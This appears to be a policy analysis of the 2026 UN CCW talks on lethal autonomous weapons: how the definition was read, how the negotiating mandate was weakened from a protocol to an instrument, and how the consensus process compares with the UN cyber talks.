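This munition is a LAWS on the chair's reading of paragraph 25, because the operators chose a category of targets but the munition determines which vehicle to hit. An empty vehicle makes no difference, since the munition is capable of killing. The classification might change if the operators had already found a particular formation of vehicles and sent the munition against it. The chair gave such a formation as an example of a "specific group of targets" determined by the personnel themselves, as distinct from a category. Yet he also said that any system with the relevant capability is included when somebody uses it, and the munition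 keeps that capability even when its operators have picked the formation. He asked delegations to read the provisions together, which leaves some room for an army to argue that its munition is not a LAWS on a particular mission.

Under the 2019 principles, this army needs no more than the one with the radar-hunting drone. It needs a responsible chain of command, a legal review if its state is obliged to conduct one, and some human-machine interaction, which choosing the profile, area and duration could provide.

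The 2026 elements are more specific about what the commander needs to know. The July draft prohibited the use of a LAWS if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and the chair announced no change to this ban on 3 September. The commander would therefore need to know how often the munition mistakes a farm lorry for a military one, and what traffic to expect during that hour. The fixed area and the time limit are the kind of restriction the December text recommends, although it sets no maximum for either. A munition that could rewrite its own target profile in flight would conflict with the measure on mission parameters. This measure appears to have remained in the final text, because Türkiye recorded its understanding that a system may still act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorized.

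Because the limit to military objects is missing, the army has a wider choice of target profiles. Under the ICRC's version, it could have searched for tanks but not for the pickup trucks that an armed group uses as transport. Without the limit, it may search for the pickups too, if it can satisfy the ordinary rules of IHL.

The munition's targets would still have to be verified, and lawyers disagree about who can do this once it is in the air. Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. At launch the commander can decide that a type of vehicle is military, but nobody yet knows which vehicle the munition will find. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that the user must be satisfied at activation that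 every possible strike in that area and period will be lawful. Sari replies that some verification can only happen after launch, so the munition has to do part of it. Sari also argues that if legal assessments could never be delegated, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

The two views would probably lead to the same decision over an empty desert. On a road with civilian traffic, the ICRC's approach would usually prevent the launch. Sari's approach might permit it if the munition could reliably abort its attack whenever civilians or civilian property were at risk, although this would make the munition much less useful to the army. The December text calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" but does not specify whether that person must make every assessment or only be responsible for it.

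### The adoption and the verdicts

After recording his reading of paragraph 25, in den Bosch suspended the meeting until 7:30 that evening and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of acting as if a meeting's last day had not ended. This may explain why the report is dated Friday 4 September, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, places the agreement on Saturday.

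The chair called the elements "a monumental result" when he presented them to the preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that they were no delegation's preferred outcome and that the work was not complete. Austria said their level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", but considered them a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. It warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not solve the outstanding issues.

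Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly finds that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for a treaty. The ICRC had called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in 2027, but insisted that a treaty would need further prohibitions. It made this assessment before the chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons.

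Türkiye joined the consensus for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate said the elements created no new legal obligations and should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye read each "must" in the text as reflecting obligations a state already had, and pointed out that it had not joined Additional Protocol I. Russia welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it, but wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It still opposed new prohibitions and argued that LAWS could reduce war's harm to civilians.

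States therefore agreed more firmly on the wording than on its legal force. Austria could accept a weak text as the start of a negotiation, while Türkiye could accept it because it did not commit anyone to negotiate.

The report's two recommendations left that choice to the parties. In den Bosch had earlier told delegations that he planned to include no recommendations and that the Review Conference should decide the way forward. The group recommended that the conference consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus on the possible arrangements for the group's future work. Neither recommendation calls for a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

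## How consensus shaped the outcome, compared with the UN cyber talks

The parties passed up a chance to open negotiations at their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. They instead gave the GGE ten more days and asked it to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". By the time the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, more governments wanted a treaty and the group had an agreed text to start from. The conference ran until the early hours of 21 November, but the parties again settled on the verb "elaborate" and did not open negotiations.

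### The competing mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they wanted the GGE to negotiate a protocol in three sessions during 2027 and give the parties a draft the same year. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The proposal contained no specific prohibitions. The seven wanted negotiators to build on the September elements and settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations, instead of holding another round of discussions first.

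On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower plan that also aimed at a protocol but allowed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States replied with a working paper dated 4 November that argued for a non-binding instrument. According to a Japanese news report on the conference documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the United States argued that states could revise such a text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The US government also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

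| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Some European governments took positions between these plans. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a protocol, according to Politico reporting cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were resisting binding rules.

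Løvold reports that early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

### A conference without an agenda

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two months earlier, Russia had let the preparatory committee confirm the rules of procedure, but the conference never adopted the rules or the agenda.

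Delegates got around the objection by meeting informally, as they had in November 2024. According to Stanciuc, Russia kept observers out, including the European Union. Despite the procedural veto, the parties could still take a decision at the end of the week. They also failed to agree on the preamble to their final declaration and did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. Their final document does not name the states that objected, so outsiders know about the last night only from diplomats' remarks to journalists and from people with a stake in the result.

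### From "negotiate" a "protocol" to "elaborate" an "instrument"

The most detailed account is by a supporter of a treaty, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It gives this sequence:

- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts of Schialer's text. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
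- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework.
- During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
- At about 2:00 the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
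- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold attributes the last two changes to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, partly confirmed this, telling AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

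The removal of "protocol" probably mattered more than the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate", which attracted most of the attention. Delegates will bargain over a text under either verb, but without "protocol" the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Løvold acknowledges that the word had gone by 2:00, before the final argument about the verb. The other late deletion, of "prohibitions or restrictions", is odd because the phrase is in the convention's full title.

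It is also hard to say how many governments blocked a protocol. Russia refused openly, so others that disliked binding rules did not have to do so. If Russia had given way, the United States or another government might have objected instead or let the text pass.

Supporters of a treaty had a veto too, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. But a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Every party has the same veto under consensus, but a government that wants no new rules loses much less when a conference fails.

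### What the parties decided

The GGE has two years to produce the instrument. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10 to 12 November. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document, the instrument should specify which IHL principles and requirements apply to LAWS and how to implement them. The group must also consider whether IHL needs codifying and developing. Its 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

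This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The parties also endorsed the September elements and added a full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention. But the GGE has to adopt its report by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol, first in the group in 2028 and again when the parties consider it.

Thöni described the result as an agreement "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could focus on what it lacked. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said the deal was better than nothing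 and showed that UN disarmament could still function. Løvold, however, sees an instrument with "no clear content and no settled legal status", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Thöni and the Swiss ministry had reason to present the week as a success and Lex International as a failure, but they hardly disagree about the facts. Thöni expects the next two years to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. The mandate allows that, but after the 3:30 deletion it does not require any prohibition. According to the ICRC, a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had already dropped out of the September elements despite broad support. Its supporters will have to restore it under the same consensus rule.

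### The UN talks on cyberspace

States have also spent more than twenty years discussing how they should behave in cyberspace, and those talks got out of a deadlock by a route that the CCW lacks. Russia first raised the subject in the UN General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly, where each member has one vote, later set up a series of small expert groups. The first met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. Its successors agreed on reports in 2010 and 2013, and the 2013 report affirmed that international law applies to what states do online.

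In 2015 a UN group of twenty experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under some of these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, attack the emergency teams that deal with computer incidents, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. States should also report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

The next UN cyber group broke down in June 2017 over international law. The United States and its allies wanted the report to affirm that the right of self-defence and international humanitarian law apply in cyberspace. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise cyberspace as a place for war, and Russia and China had similar reservations.

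In December 2018 the General Assembly broke the deadlock by voting to create two rival groups. Russia's proposal for a working group open to all UN members passed by 119 votes to 46, and a US proposal for another small expert group passed by 138 to 12. Both groups began work in 2019 and adopted reports by consensus in 2021. A second open working group finished in July 2025 with a consensus report that provided for a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. According to dig.watch, the chair called this a victory for multilateralism and urged delegations to keep to a single track from then on. The mechanism was to hold its first session, on organizational matters, by March 2026.

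### Where the two processes differ

日本時事新聞 contrasts consensus in the CCW with majority voting in the General Assembly. The comparisons with the cyber talks, whether of decision rules, texts or deadlocks, are inferences from the history of the two processes.

The parent body made more difference than membership. The cyber expert groups had between fifteen and twenty-five members, whereas any party can join the CCW group, yet the small groups failed in 2005 and 2017. The General Assembly can create a group by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could prevent it from creating the other's group in 2018. Both groups still wrote their reports by consensus, so the vote settled only who would meet and what they would discuss. Even so, a failed group did not end the process or confine states to the same forum. When the CCW parties cannot agree on a negotiation, they can only renew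 the existing group on terms that every objector accepts. Russia, which used a majority in New York to create a forum that the United States opposed, has used consensus in Geneva to frustrate a majority.

The cyber norms also offer some support for the US view that a voluntary text can be useful. They are addressed to states and go beyond what the law clearly required, for example on reporting vulnerabilities. Neither is true of most of the CCW's guiding principles. The September elements, with their recommended limits on area and duration, are closer to the cyber norms. But voluntary norms cannot oblige a government to comply. In December 2015, a few months after the cyber experts, including one from Russia, agreed that states should not damage critical infrastructure, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence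 officers over attacks on the Ukrainian grid; Russia denied involvement.

The cyber group of 2017 collapsed partly because its members would not all affirm that IHL applies in cyberspace. Five months later, the CCW group did affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS, and Russia and the United States now use this agreement as an argument against a treaty. The United States takes much the same position in both settings, but Russia has long proposed a binding treaty on information security.

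The cyber experts eventually reached a partial answer in their 2021 report, which noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict and left "how and when" its principles apply for further study. France attempted something similar for LAWS with its hybrid document. The versions with binding and non-binding parts that appeared on the last night were dropped before the night was over.

### Staying with consensus or leaving it

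Japan made the usual case for consensus when it told the UN in 2024 that effective rules required agreement among all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Recent experience with landmines supports this concern. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

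The other side can point to results. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003, and states have twice gone elsewhere when the convention disappointed them:

- In 1996 the parties tightened the CCW's rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they adopted one in 1997.
- In 2006 a review conference declined to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began a separate process, and more than a hundred states adopted a ban in 2008.

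China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. But the states that did join have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The cluster munition treaty also gave its supporters more bargaining power inside the CCW. When the United States and others promoted a weaker protocol there in 2011, dozens of states were able to reject it because they already had a treaty.

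Autonomous weapons would be harder than mines to ban through a treaty outside the CCW. A government can count and destroy its mines, but the same drone may or may not need an operator's approval for each strike, depending on its software. Such a treaty would therefore rely more heavily on its members' good faith, as would a protocol within the CCW.

States can also take the issue to the General Assembly. It passed its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution, a year later, led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members, not only CCW parties. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted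 against, and China abstained.

That majority would be enough to start a negotiation in the Assembly, which is how states made the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. So far, states have used it only to pressure the Geneva talks. The vote also overstates support for a treaty, since a government can favour "an instrument" and still oppose a binding one.

The Arms Trade Treaty suggests a compromise. States negotiated it under a consensus rule until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013. Days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The major exporters had helped to write it, and the United States voted for it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could be adopted the same way if only a few minor military powers objected, but the current objectors include the United States and Russia.

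The case for consensus is stronger for a voluntary instrument than for a treaty. The United States has offered to work on voluntary rules, which are worth more if the main military powers accept them. Under consensus, governments that insist on binding law would have to wait for the United States and Russia to change their policies. They could negotiate elsewhere without leaving the GGE, but that might produce two texts, and the military powers would be free to follow the weaker one.
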